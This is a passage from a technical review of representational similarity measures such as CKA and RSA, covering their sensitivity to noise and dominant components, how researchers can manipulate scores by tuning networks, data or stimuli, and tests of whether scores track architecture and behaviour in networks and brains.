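CKA is robust only to weak noise, however. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that CKA drops when one of two otherwise identical systems also has strong random activity, spread over many more directions than there are stimuli. If the original responses have $k$ dimensions and there are $n$ stimuli, CKA falls to roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$ or less. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 stimuli, that is about 0.1 or less, even though all the original responses are still there. Shuffling the stimuli would give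 about the same score, so the score provides no evidence of the match.

A more selective remedy is to weight each feature or unit of a model separately, using the weights that best fit the brain data, as in the comparison of nine networks with human IT cortex. In the example with swapped strengths, dividing the first system's shape variance by 9 and multiplying its colour variance by 9 produces a perfect match. Reweighting helps much less when the systems already share their dominant feature. If one system encodes shape and colour and the other encodes shape and texture, with shape three times as strong in both, the best reweighting removes colour from the first system, which raises CKA from 0.988 to 0.994. The missing texture still has almost no effect on the score.

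With thousands of units and a few dozen stimuli, some set of weights will fit the noise in the recordings, so a researcher must choose the weights on one set of stimuli and compute the score on another. Even then, the reweighted score measures only whether a model contains the features that the brain represents, while the original score also depends on whether the model and the brain give those features similar strengths. If all models fit about equally well after reweighting, they may contain the same features, or the weights may have compensated for the differences between them.

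### Testing dimensions separately

Instead of changing the weights in a single score, researchers can give each dimension a score of its own. Gauthaman and colleagues did this for the aligned dimensions of two people's visual cortices. For the $k$-th largest dimension, they computed

$$r_k=\frac{\Sigma_k(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\Sigma_k(X,X)\,\Sigma_k(Y,Y)}}$$

Here $\Sigma_k(X,Y)$ is the covariance between the two people's responses along that dimension, and $\Sigma_k(X,X)$ is the covariance between one person's responses to two presentations of the same images. Noise differs between presentations, so it averages out of every term. For the shape-and-colour and shape-and-texture systems, the result would be 1 for the first dimension and 0 for the second, regardless of how strong the shape dimension is.

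This approach requires a lot of data because each small dimension is still noisy on its own. Each participant in the study saw up to 10,000 images, most of them three times, and the researchers had to average over groups of neighbouring dimensions to detect the smaller ones. The ratio also assumes that both systems give their shared dimensions similar strengths. For the systems with swapped strengths, it would be 0.33 for the first dimension and 3 for the second, and a value of 3 can't be read as a correlation. Two human brains may be similar enough to avoid this problem, but a brain and a network often won't be.

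*Universal dimensions of visual representation* uses linear regression to predict each principal component of one network from all the units of another, rather than matching dimensions by size. It tests the predictions on new images and scores each component by its median accuracy over many other networks. If two networks shared the same two components but with their strengths swapped, both components would score 1, as they should. In brain data, a low score could still mean either that a dimension is peculiar to one system or that it is noise, and only repeated measurements can distinguish them.

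Sometimes only the similarity matrix is available, as when people rate how alike two objects are. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. The method looks for a matrix $W$ with no negative entries, one row per stimulus and one column per dimension, such that $WW^\top$ reproduces the similarity matrix. An entry might record how strongly a lion counts as an animal. To choose the number of dimensions, the method hides some of the similarities and checks how well the others predict them.

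Mahner and colleagues compared this method with RSA in simulations. They built similarity matrices from four independent ways of grouping the stimuli, added noise, and measured how often each method detected the groupings. RSA compares each grouping with the whole matrix, where the other three groupings and the noise obscure it. The new method compares each grouping with the single dimension that matches it best, and uses separate data to choose that dimension so the choice doesn't inflate the result. It detected the groupings at much higher levels of noise than RSA did. Its advantage was even larger in simulations that used correlated dimensions of unequal size, taken from human similarity judgements. There, it remained sensitive to dimensions that contributed little variance, which RSA rarely detected.

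The simulations suited the method because each matrix really was a sum of non-negative dimensions. When the researchers made the dimensions more diffuse and overlapping, the method recovered them less accurately. They also applied it to brain recordings, network responses and behavioural data, and found between 2 and 268 dimensions. The true dimensions of those datasets are unknown, so the evidence that the method is more sensitive to small dimensions comes from the simulations. The test also requires the researcher to name a property, such as whether an object is alive, before checking whether a system represents it. RSA between two systems requires no such hypothesis, which is one reason researchers still use it despite its dependence on the largest components.

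## Deliberate manipulation of the score

If a few directions or stimuli determine most of a score, anyone who controls them can control the score. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved how far linear CKA falls when some of the responses shift, then trained networks to produce CKA values they had chosen beforehand. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and optimized them until they scored close to 1 against brain recordings.

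### Moving a subset of the responses

Take a centred representation $X$ and make a copy of it. In the copy, leave the responses to a subset $S$ of the stimuli where they are, and move all the others by the same distance $c$ in the same direction. The geometry within each group stays the same, and only the offset between the groups changes. Davari and colleagues proved that as $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

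$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{P}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the stimuli in $S$, $\bar x_S$ is their mean response, $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all responses, and $P$ is the participation ratio of $X$.

When the shift is large, the copy's similarity matrix depends almost entirely on which group each stimulus belongs to. The limit is the cosine between this two-group pattern and the original similarity matrix. The product of the first two factors is the share of the original variance that lies between the groups, so the limit is 0 if the groups originally had the same mean. The factor $\sqrt P$ appears because CKA divides by the norm of the original similarity matrix, and for a given total variance, this norm is smaller when the variance is spread over more dimensions. The direction of the shift doesn't affect the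 limit.

In the four-picture example, the result depends heavily on which of system A's responses move. Moving the responses to both vehicles gives a limit of 0.97, because the shift only widens the separation between animals and vehicles, which already accounts for 80% of the variance. Moving the responses to the dog and the truck gives 0.24. Moving the responses to the dog and the car gives 0, because the responses to the cat and the truck are opposite and average to zero.

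Such a shift may not affect the next layer at all. Each unit in that layer computes a weighted sum of the responses, and the shift adds nothing to the sum if the unit's weights are orthogonal to the shift. Suppose system A gains a third unit that responds strongly to the dog and the car and not at all to the other two pictures. If the next layer gives this unit a weight of zero, the network's output stays the same, while CKA with the original system approaches 0. If the next layer's weights already use every direction, they would have to change before the shift could leave the output unchanged.

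Davari and colleagues also considered a linear classifier that separates $S$ from the other stimuli. If the shift runs parallel to the classifier's boundary, every response stays on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it. The classifier therefore works equally well on the original and shifted representations, even as the CKA between them falls.

They tested the result on 20,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, half from one cube and half from a neighbouring cube. When they moved the second cube away, linear CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA also fell at larger bandwidths, although the theorem does not cover it. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, the score did not change. This probably does not show robustness, because at this bandwidth the kernel similarity of almost every pair of such points is near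 0, and even unrelated sets of points would score near 1.

### One outlier among 10,000 stimuli

The subset can be a single stimulus. After centring, moving one response has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way, so the formula covers both cases. With 10,000 stimuli, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is 1/9,999. If the moved response originally had average length, the second factor is 1, and with a participation ratio of 25 the third is 5. The limit is therefore about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 responses are identical in both versions. Shuffling the stimuli in one of the two representations would give the same score on average, because the outlier reduces the copy's participation ratio to 1.

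The limit describes an extreme outlier, however. Suppose again that $P$ is 25, that the responses don't otherwise vary along the direction of the shift, and that the division into moved and unmoved stimuli accounts for almost none of the original variance. CKA is then close to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}},\qquad t=\sqrt P\,\rho(1-\rho)\,\frac{c^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}$$

The following table gives the distance at which CKA falls to 0.5, as a multiple of the typical length of a response:

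| Stimuli moved, out of 10,000 | Distance at which CKA is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 59 |

Moving a single response by ten typical lengths lowers CKA only to 0.999, but moving the responses to half of the stimuli by little more than one typical length halves it.

Davari and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the responses of the last layer before the output to 10,000 training images, and moved the responses to one class in a direction that left a linear classifier more than 90% accurate. CKA fell to nearly 0. Moving the response to a single image also lowered CKA to nearly 0, but only at a relatively large distance.

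### Networks tuned to a chosen CKA map

Researchers often compare architectures by their CKA maps, which show the CKA between every pair of layers. Davari and colleagues tested whether they could change a trained network's map without changing its performance. They trained the network further with two penalties, one for departing from its original outputs and one for the difference between its CKA map and a target map. They reduced the weight of the map penalty whenever accuracy on held-out images fell by more than a small tolerance, and increased it otherwise.

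Their main network had nine layers, eight of them convolutional, and classified CIFAR-10 images. They also used a vision transformer with eight blocks. In one condition they made the first and last layers as similar as possible, in another they did this for all layers, and in a third they made all layers as dissimilar as possible. The table gives the accuracy on test images after tuning:

| Network and kernel | Original | First and last layers similar | All layers similar | All layers dissimilar |
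|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Convolutional, RBF, bandwidth 0.2 | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Convolutional, RBF, bandwidth 0.4 | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional, RBF, bandwidth 0.8 | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Transformer, linear | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

Raising the similarity between layers reduced performance by at most 0.6 percentage points. Lowering it caused an equally small drop for the convolutional network with linear CKA, but the drop was 3.5 points for the transformer and 4.2 points for the convolutional network at an RBF bandwidth of 0.4. The claim that one can alter CKA without affecting performance therefore holds better for raising the score than for lowering it.

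The target map can be arbitrary. Davari and colleagues made the convolutional network's map resemble drawings of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. They also revisited the bright blocks in the maps of large networks by giving wider versions of ResNet-34 nearly the same map as the standard version. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at two times the usual width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. Four widened networks of another convolutional design, VGG, lost at most 0.4 percentage points in the same test.

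Testing on new stimuli doesn't necessarily expose the manipulation. The researchers tuned the wide ResNets using only CIFAR-10, but the networks' maps still resembled the standard network's on images of lymph-node tissue. The main network's average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images also barely changed, from 66.0% to between 65.5% and 66.0%.

To see how the tuning had worked, the researchers plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers they had made similar. A group of images from a single class had moved far away from all the others. The researchers had not specified this subset translation. It emerged from the optimisation, and the resulting pattern closely resembles the dominant datapoints that arise in ordinary training.

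Two networks with similar accuracy can still behave differently. If one classifies 85.9% of images correctly and the other 85.4%, up to 28.7% of images could be classified correctly by only one of them. The penalty on the outputs makes such a large difference unlikely, but the evidence that the networks behave alike is mainly their accuracy. Their internal processing must also differ, because a network can shift the representations of a group of images only if it detects something the images have in common. CKA correctly registers this change in geometry, but the score does not show how little the change affects the output.

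### Synthetic data tuned to match brain recordings

Cloos and colleagues studied what a dataset must contain to score highly against brain data. They started with a matrix of random numbers the same size as a set of neural recordings. Because the similarity measures are differentiable, the researchers could compute how a small change to each number would affect the score. They repeatedly adjusted all the numbers to raise the score and stopped when it was close to 1.

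The recordings came from five experiments with monkeys:

| Brain area | Samples in the comparison | Neurons | What the classifier had to decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 72 conditions at 15 times | 727 | whether colour or motion was relevant |
| Frontal eye field | 42 conditions at 11 times | 1,220 | whether colour or motion was relevant |
| Primary motor cortex | 391 trials at 10 times | 141 | direction of reach, out of 8 |
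| Inferior temporal cortex | 3,200 trials | 168 | object category, out of 8 |
| Early visual areas V1 and V2 | 135 trials at 2 times | 205 | texture or noise |

The researchers first reduced the prefrontal cortex recordings to 448 principal components and the frontal eye field recordings to 278, enough to carry 99% of the variance in each. In both experiments, the monkey saw moving coloured dots and judged either their colour or their motion, depending on a cue. As each synthetic dataset improved, the researchers compared how well a linear classifier could decode the task variable from it and from the real recordings.

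They used six measures: CKA, ordinary linear regression, ridge regression (which penalises large weights), normalised Bures similarity, and angular versions of CKA and Procrustes distance. Normalised Bures similarity is the Procrustes overlap from the earlier comparison of CKA with whitening. The angular versions take the arccosine of CKA or of this overlap and rescale it so that 1 again means a perfect match.

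In the frontal eye field data, synthetic data with a CKA close to 1 encoded the relevant cue less well than the real neurons did. The same happened with linear regression without cross-validation, and even with cross-validated ridge regression at some penalty strengths. A model could therefore score almost perfectly against this brain area while lacking some of the information the monkey needed for the task. In some other cases, the classifier did better on the synthetic data than on the recordings. The researchers suspected that the optimisation had removed noise, but deleting the small components from the recordings did not reproduce the improvement.

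The order in which the synthetic data acquired the components explains the missing information. The component with the most variance always came first. When the researchers maximised angular Procrustes similarity, components with less variance followed at moderate scores, but with CKA they appeared only when the score was very high. In a two-dimensional test case, both components appeared together if they had equal variance, and CKA became less sensitive to the second one as its variance shrank. Random Gaussian data with the same variances as the recordings gave almost the same curves, so the order depended largely on the distribution of variance, regardless of what the neurons encoded.

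Cloos and colleagues derived the reason by replacing one component $k$ of a dataset with noise of equal variance. The similarity to the original then becomes approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

where NBS is normalised Bures similarity and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$. The arccosine is steepest near a perfect match, which makes the angular measures more sensitive still to small losses.

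### No common threshold for a good score

The researchers also recorded the score at which the synthetic data had gained 90% of the decodable task information in the recordings. For the prefrontal data, this score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. It also varied between datasets for the same measure. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal data, but the frontal eye field data required more than 0.8.

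Part of the variation comes from the scales. For the earlier pair of systems, which share a dominant shape feature, the linear CKA of 0.99 becomes an angular CKA of 0.90, and the Procrustes overlap of 0.90 becomes an angular score of 0.71. Angular CKA is a rescaling of CKA, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.90 carries no information about the systems.

The value expected by chance also depends on the size of the data. In the frontal eye field data, which has 462 samples, ordinary regression on 278 columns of pure noise explains about 60% of the variance on average. In the prefrontal data, which has 1,080 samples, regression on 448 columns of noise explains about 41%. Without cross-validation, a value of 0.6 is therefore no better than chance for the frontal eye field data but well above chance for the prefrontal data.

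Cloos and colleagues optimised two measures at once towards different targets to find out whether the score on one limits the score on the other. On the frontal eye field data, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a much lower Procrustes score. CKA and two common versions of RSA were mostly independent, so one could be high while the other was low. Only the version of RSA that Williams had proved equivalent to CKA always matched it.

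### Responses, measures and stimuli

The constructions so far change the responses, which requires control over a network's training or over the data. A researcher can also change a score without changing the responses, by choosing a different measure or preparing the data differently. Murphy and colleagues found that plain and debiased CKA can lead to opposite conclusions about the same brain recordings. Because dozens of variants are available, someone without access to the network can raise the reported score by trying them all and reporting the highest value.

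Using a different measure can also undo the effect of manipulating the responses. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) moved 2% of the points in each of two datasets, each point in its own random direction. One dataset had 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions, and the other had 10,000 responses from a vision transformer. As the points moved farther, CKA and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap both fell to nearly 0. The distant points affected the overlap because the researchers had computed it with inner products. A point with a very long response can have a large inner product with many others and so count as their "nearest" neighbour.

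They instead propose a score based on triplets of stimuli, the probability that two systems agree on whether stimulus A is closer to B or to C. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for unrelated systems. Moving 2% of the points leaves 94% of the triplets untouched, so a perfect score cannot drop below 0.94, however far the points move. This guarantee weakens quickly as more points move, and moving half of them leaves only an eighth of the triplets untouched.

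A score can be manipulated through the choice of stimuli, without changing the networks or the formula. The selection of dog photographs in the Re-Align competition lowered CKA in this way. How far a selection can move the score depends on the measure. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues drew 500 random subsets of ImageNet and found that RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth varied slightly more than linear CKA, even though they used three times as many images for it. Local measures may therefore be easier to manipulate by choosing stimuli. This kind of manipulation is also the hardest to notice afterwards, because each reported score is correct for the stimuli used. Recomputing the score on an independent sample would reveal it, but might not reveal that the networks themselves had been tuned, since the tuned ResNets kept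 their altered maps on new images.

### Whether this affects honest comparisons

Ordinary training does not aim for a particular CKA map, so the experiments show that misleading scores are possible but not that they are common. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it. They acknowledge that many applications may never encounter some of the problematic changes, and they urge caution mainly when researchers don't know or control how a model was trained, as with models downloaded from the internet. The synthetic data of Cloos and colleagues are even further from ordinary practice. For the frontal eye field, the optimisation could adjust more than 128,000 numbers independently, while a network has to produce all its responses from the stimuli with one set of weights.

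Evidence also suggests that high scores are informative when nobody has optimised them. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), the probability that two representations supported similar accuracy approached 1 as their similarity approached 1. This held for three definitions of similarity, which allowed rotations, rotations with scaling, or any affine transformation. Low scores were much less informative, since representations with low scores often supported equally good performance.

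Ordinary training can produce the same effects. The networks with dominant datapoints were not trained to create outliers. Davari and colleagues also compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one that had memorised random labels and one with untrained weights. The first layers had relatively high CKA, although their filters looked very different and their features were not equally useful to a linear classifier. The similarity of the input images may explain those scores, and it would affect any honest comparison of early layers too. Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the two dot-judging tasks and compared them with the recordings in the usual way. The choice of measure changed which networks scored as most like the brain, and even whether the networks did better than simple baselines made from the recordings.

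The dispute is therefore about which of the many possible versions of a network tend to result from training. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise results on this for networks with one hidden layer. One can duplicate existing hidden units, add new ones whose contributions to the output cancel, or strengthen a unit's response while weakening its outgoing weights. With the common ReLU activation (rectification), all of these changes can leave the output exactly the same for every possible input, in which case no behavioural test could detect them.

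A sufficiently wide network can produce almost any RSA score. Theiss and colleagues measure RSA as the Pearson correlation between uncentred similarity matrices, leaving out the diagonal. If the number of stimuli is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, such a network can, except in special cases, come arbitrarily close to a correlation of 1 or −1 with any reference, including a brain area. For 92 photographs, 4,185 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough. With more stimuli, this is no longer guaranteed in general, so a larger stimulus set can restrict the achievable scores. But if the reference is another network with the same activation, the correlation can still come arbitrarily close to 1 for any number of stimuli, even if the two networks compute different functions. *Contravariance Theory*, which argues that minimal solutions to hard tasks align strongly, also proves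 that linear CKA can approach 0 for networks with the same function.

The same analysis also gives the best argument that ordinary comparisons are safer. Theiss and colleagues considered the versions of a network that compute the same function with the smallest sum of squared weights. These versions have no units that contribute nothing to the output, because such units would only add to the sum. The remaining features affect the geometry in proportion to their contribution to the output. Under some further conditions, the similarity matrix is then unique, whatever the network's width. Many training procedures penalise squared weights, which pushes networks towards this minimum, but a real network may not reach it exactly, and the proof does not cover deep networks.

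Simulations of linear networks suggest that this selection can matter more than the function itself. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), how well one network's responses could be predicted from another's depended mainly on whether the representations were task-specific. Pairs of networks with the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs with different functions. Comparisons between networks trained by the same procedure are therefore easier to interpret than comparisons between a network and a brain, because no one knows whether evolution and learning have minimised anything similar in the brain.

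## Tests against known mechanisms and behaviour

Researchers can check whether similarity scores track computation by applying them to systems whose workings they already know. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used an artificial network in place of the brain and tested whether the usual comparison methods could identify its architecture from a list of candidates. Other groups have compared scores with networks' behaviour, or have fed one network's responses into another to see whether the second can use them.

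### Identifying a known architecture

The candidates were six image-recognition networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, CORnet-S has recurrent connections, ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer alternates between combining patches of the image and combining features. Each target had a candidate with the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights, except that the two MLP-Mixers had identical weights. The researchers recorded 3,000 units from each target layer while the networks processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects from Brain-Score. The recordings had no measurement noise and the correct architecture was always among the candidates, so the same test on a brain would be much harder.

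Linear CKA gave the correct architecture the highest score for the targets tested, although some wrong candidates came close. Linear regression, which predicts each target unit from a candidate's responses, ranked a wrong architecture first at several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. At some layers of ResNet18 it ranked CORnet-S first, which would have led a researcher to infer recurrent connections that ResNet18 doesn't have. Recording all the units in each layer instead of 3,000 widened the gap between the CKA scores of the correct candidate and the others.

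Many architectures had nearly the same regression scores against real monkey recordings, with a standard deviation across architectures below 0.03 in three of the four visual areas tested. AlexNet also predicted the monkeys' neurons about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. A near-tie on a brain benchmark may therefore mean that the method has reached its limit, rather than that all the architectures are equally good models.

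Neuroscientists often want to test a general principle, such as whether the brain does something like attention, rather than a specific architecture. To see whether similarity scores can do this, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, excluding each target's own architecture. The two classes' CKA scores did not differ significantly at one layer of VGG13, seven layers of ResNet34 and seven layers of the transformer ViT-L/16. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks from the two classes usually overlapped, so a researcher who tests only one network of each kind could easily get the wrong answer.

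### How the stimuli affect identification

The same study varied the images. For each target layer, the researchers computed an identifiability index,

$$\frac{s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{correct}}+\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the score of the correct candidate and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the others. The index was lowest for 135 images of texture and noise, which Brain-Score uses for the early visual areas V1 and V2, even at the early layers that should correspond to those areas. It was higher for the synthetic objects and for 3,000 photographs from ImageNet. Another 3,000 pictures from the web did as well as the ImageNet photographs or better, although all the targets had learned from ImageNet.

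Han and colleagues conclude that architectures are easier to identify when the images are more natural. But the texture set also has far fewer images, which inflates plain CKA. For random responses with 3,000 units per system, the approximation given earlier yields a chance score of about 0.96 with 135 stimuli and 0.50 with 3,000. Compressing scores near the top of the scale would lower the index regardless of image content. Repeating the test with 135 photographs would separate the effect of image type from that of set size.

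A positive index doesn't guarantee a correct identification, because it compares the correct candidate's score with the average of the others. If the correct candidate scores 0.80 and the five wrong ones score 0.85, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.35, the index is 0.25, even though a wrong candidate has the highest score.

Han and colleagues suggest designing stimuli around a specific difference between architectures instead of measuring overall fit. For example, the early layers of a network with only local connections should not show interactions between distant parts of an image, while those of a densely connected network might.

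### When training conditions reverse the conclusion

Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons* that methodological choices, including the stimuli and the similarity measure, can "even invert the conclusions" of a comparison. The experiments in this short conference paper vary the size of the random initial weights and the number of units, so they support the claim more directly for training conditions than for stimuli.

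In one case, four linear networks learned the same task and ended up with the same function on average, but whether their similarity matrices were alike depended on the size of their initial weights. In another, wide networks each learned one of two different tasks, and they looked dissimilar, as they should, when they started from small weights but similar when they started from large ones.

The earlier formula for random layers suggests why. A wide network with large random weights can learn a task while barely changing its first layer, so two such networks score high because they received the same stimuli, even if they learned different tasks. In nonlinear networks trained on a simple logical task, RSA scores also depended on the initial weights and the width, and did not always rise or fall consistently as these changed.

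### Choosing between feature models

RSA can also compare a set of stimulus features with a response, such as the time people take to recognise a word. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated this use in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, so they knew which features had produced the responses. The true model had 20 features. For a rival model, they kept 15 of these and replaced the other five with new values that had the same correlations with the rest. They then used regression and RSA to choose between the two models, given 200 stimuli and one noisy response to each.

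The researchers generated the responses in three ways. In the first, the response was a weighted sum of ten of the features. In the other two, they computed the correlation distances between stimuli from all 20 features and placed the stimuli along a line that preserved those distances as well as possible. The response was the stimulus's position on the line, either as it stood or after an S-shaped transformation. The table shows how often each method chose the true model in 1,000 simulations:

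| Source of the response | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Position on the line | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Position after an S-shaped transformation | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Both RSA columns use correlation distance between the features, which also produced the responses in the last two rows. With Euclidean distance, Pearson RSA was correct only 85.4% and 83.4% of the time in those rows. RSA's advantage over regression therefore depends on using a distance that matches how the responses arose, and researchers studying real data usually don't know how they arose.

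The simulations also show that the stimulus set can affect accuracy even when the response stays the same. In the weighted-sum case, ten features had no influence on the response. When Gao and colleagues raised the correlation among these irrelevant features from 0.2 to 0.8, the accuracy of Pearson RSA fell from 91.6% to 76.1%, while the accuracy of regression barely changed. Regression can give irrelevant features a weight near zero, but ordinary RSA counts them in every distance. A researcher could produce the same change by selecting stimuli in which those features vary together.

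Adding 40 unrelated features instead raised the accuracy of Pearson RSA to 98.5%. This may be because correlation distance subtracts each stimulus's mean over all features. The response was the sum of ten equally weighted features, so subtracting the mean removes half of the relevant direction when there are 20 features but only a sixth when there are 60.

Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on 4,026 English words. They compared nine measures of word frequency with nine measures of emotional tone as predictors of how quickly people recognise a word. Earlier research gave strong reason to expect frequency to be the better predictor, and every method ranked it higher on the full set. But RSA with correlation distance ranked it higher in only 72.8% of random 50-word samples, compared with 98.2% for RSA with Euclidean distance and 99.0% for regression. The nine frequency measures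 largely rise and fall together, and correlation distance discards a word's overall level across them.

Reweighting features to fit the data can reveal shared features that differ in strength, but it did not help to choose between models. In simulated fMRI data with little noise, it raised the true model's correlation with held-out data from 0.37 to 0.62. It raised the rival model's correlation by about as much, from 0.33 to 0.59, so a higher score after reweighting does not show that a model is correct. With more noise that was correlated across neighbouring voxels, reweighting reduced the share of correct choices from 72.8% to 67.6%.

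### Which scores track behaviour

Different architectures can behave alike, so architecture may not be the right standard for testing similarity measures. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) tested which measures give high scores to networks that make similar decisions. It compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. Some kept ImageNet's categories but altered the images, for example by reducing objects to silhouettes, while others used new tasks, such as classifying faces or flowers. The paper defines eight similarity measures and nine measures of behaviour, although the numbers in one caption are nine and ten.

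To obtain behaviour on every dataset, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's responses, mainly from the layer before the output. They compared the classifiers' decisions on new images in several ways, including whether two networks misclassified the same images, confused the same categories, and assigned similar probabilities to each category. For each dataset, they correlated behavioural similarity with representational similarity across all pairs of networks. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear regression and 0.22 for canonical correlation analysis.

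These results agree with those of Han and colleagues that regression is flexible enough to hide differences. Trained networks could even predict the responses of untrained ones. But different measures do well on the two tests. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units, best separated convolutional networks from transformers, while the behavioural measures hardly separated them. A researcher who wants to identify an architecture may therefore need a different measure from one who wants to predict decisions.

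A correlation of 0.66 means that CKA accounts for about 44% of the variation in behavioural similarity between pairs. Some of that probably comes from the easy distinction between trained networks and the untrained ones, which had random weights. If four of the 19 networks were untrained, 66 of the 171 pairs would contain at least one. Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained networks by 3.73 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.6 for regression and canonical correlation analysis. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked mainly at such coarse differences. Cui and colleagues had found little relation between CKA and differences in accuracy among networks that differed only in their random initial weights. The two studies measured behaviour differently, but CKA may well detect large differences between networks and miss small ones.

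The choice of readout also favours measures of geometry. If two representations differ only in rotation and scale, linear classifiers trained on them in the same way can make the same decisions. Bo and colleagues note that a readout from only a few units could favour other measures. The correlation concerns what a new linear readout can obtain from a layer, and doesn't show whether the network's own later layers use that information.

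### One function, many geometries

*Not all solutions are created equal* explains mathematically why scores and function can come apart. It analyses a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, which computes $\hat y=W_2W_1x$ and has the hidden response $h=W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, one can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The two changes cancel in the output, but the inner product between the hidden responses to stimuli $i$ and $j$ becomes

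$$x_i^\top W_1^\top Q^\top Q\,W_1x_j$$

This generally changes the geometry unless $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. The earlier pair of systems with swapped strengths is an example. Suppose both networks have to report shape and colour. One multiplies shape by 3 in its first layer and divides it by 3 in the second, and the other does the same with colour. Both answer correctly for every stimulus, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.22.

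This freedom disappears under certain constraints. For example, minimising the sum of the squared weights makes the similarity matrix unique, as it does in the nonlinear networks that Theiss and colleagues studied. In the example, each network with unequal strengths has a sum of $9+1+\tfrac19+1$, or about 11.1, while a network that gives both features a strength of 1 has a sum of 4. Two networks that reach this minimum have a CKA of 1.

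Another constraint minimises the size of the hidden responses together with the second layer's weights. It also makes the similarity matrix unique, but this matrix can differ from the one produced by minimising all the weights. In the paper's example of learning a hierarchy of items, it reflected only the hierarchy, while the matrix from minimising all the weights also reflected similarities among the inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and each have a unique similarity matrix, yet score below 1 because they satisfy different constraints.

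Networks that compute the same function generalise equally well, so performance on new inputs doesn't force them into one geometry. Robustness to input noise doesn't either, because the effect of that noise depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Robustness to noise in the weights does constrain the geometry, because an error in a second-layer weight does more damage when the hidden responses are large, and an error in a first-layer weight does more damage when the second layer amplifies it. The networks that best withstand such errors are exactly those that minimise hidden responses and second-layer weights together. The paper suggests that a need to withstand faulty connections could lead brains and networks to similar representations, but it doesn't test this on brains.

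Nonlinear networks also have some freedom to change their hidden responses without changing their predictions. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden responses to 1,024 training images until they formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same. The researchers also tested changes that preserve the output exactly, and most of the altered networks were more sensitive to errors in their weights than the original, as the linear theory predicts.

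### What high similarity guarantees

Different geometries can support the same function, but near-identical representations should support nearly the same uses. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* makes this precise with a measure based on reconstruction. To compare representations $X$ and $Y$, one finds the map $\psi$ from an allowed family that best predicts $Y$ from $X$, and computes

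$$S(X\to Y)=1-\frac{\min_\psi \mathrm{MSE}(Y,\psi(X))}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error, so $S$ is the share of the variance in $Y$ that the map explains. The similarity score is the lower of $S(X\to Y)$ and $S(Y\to X)$. Allowing more maps, such as all affine maps (any linear map plus a constant) instead of only rotations, can raise the score but never lower it. Two representations may therefore differ for one kind of readout and be equivalent for another.

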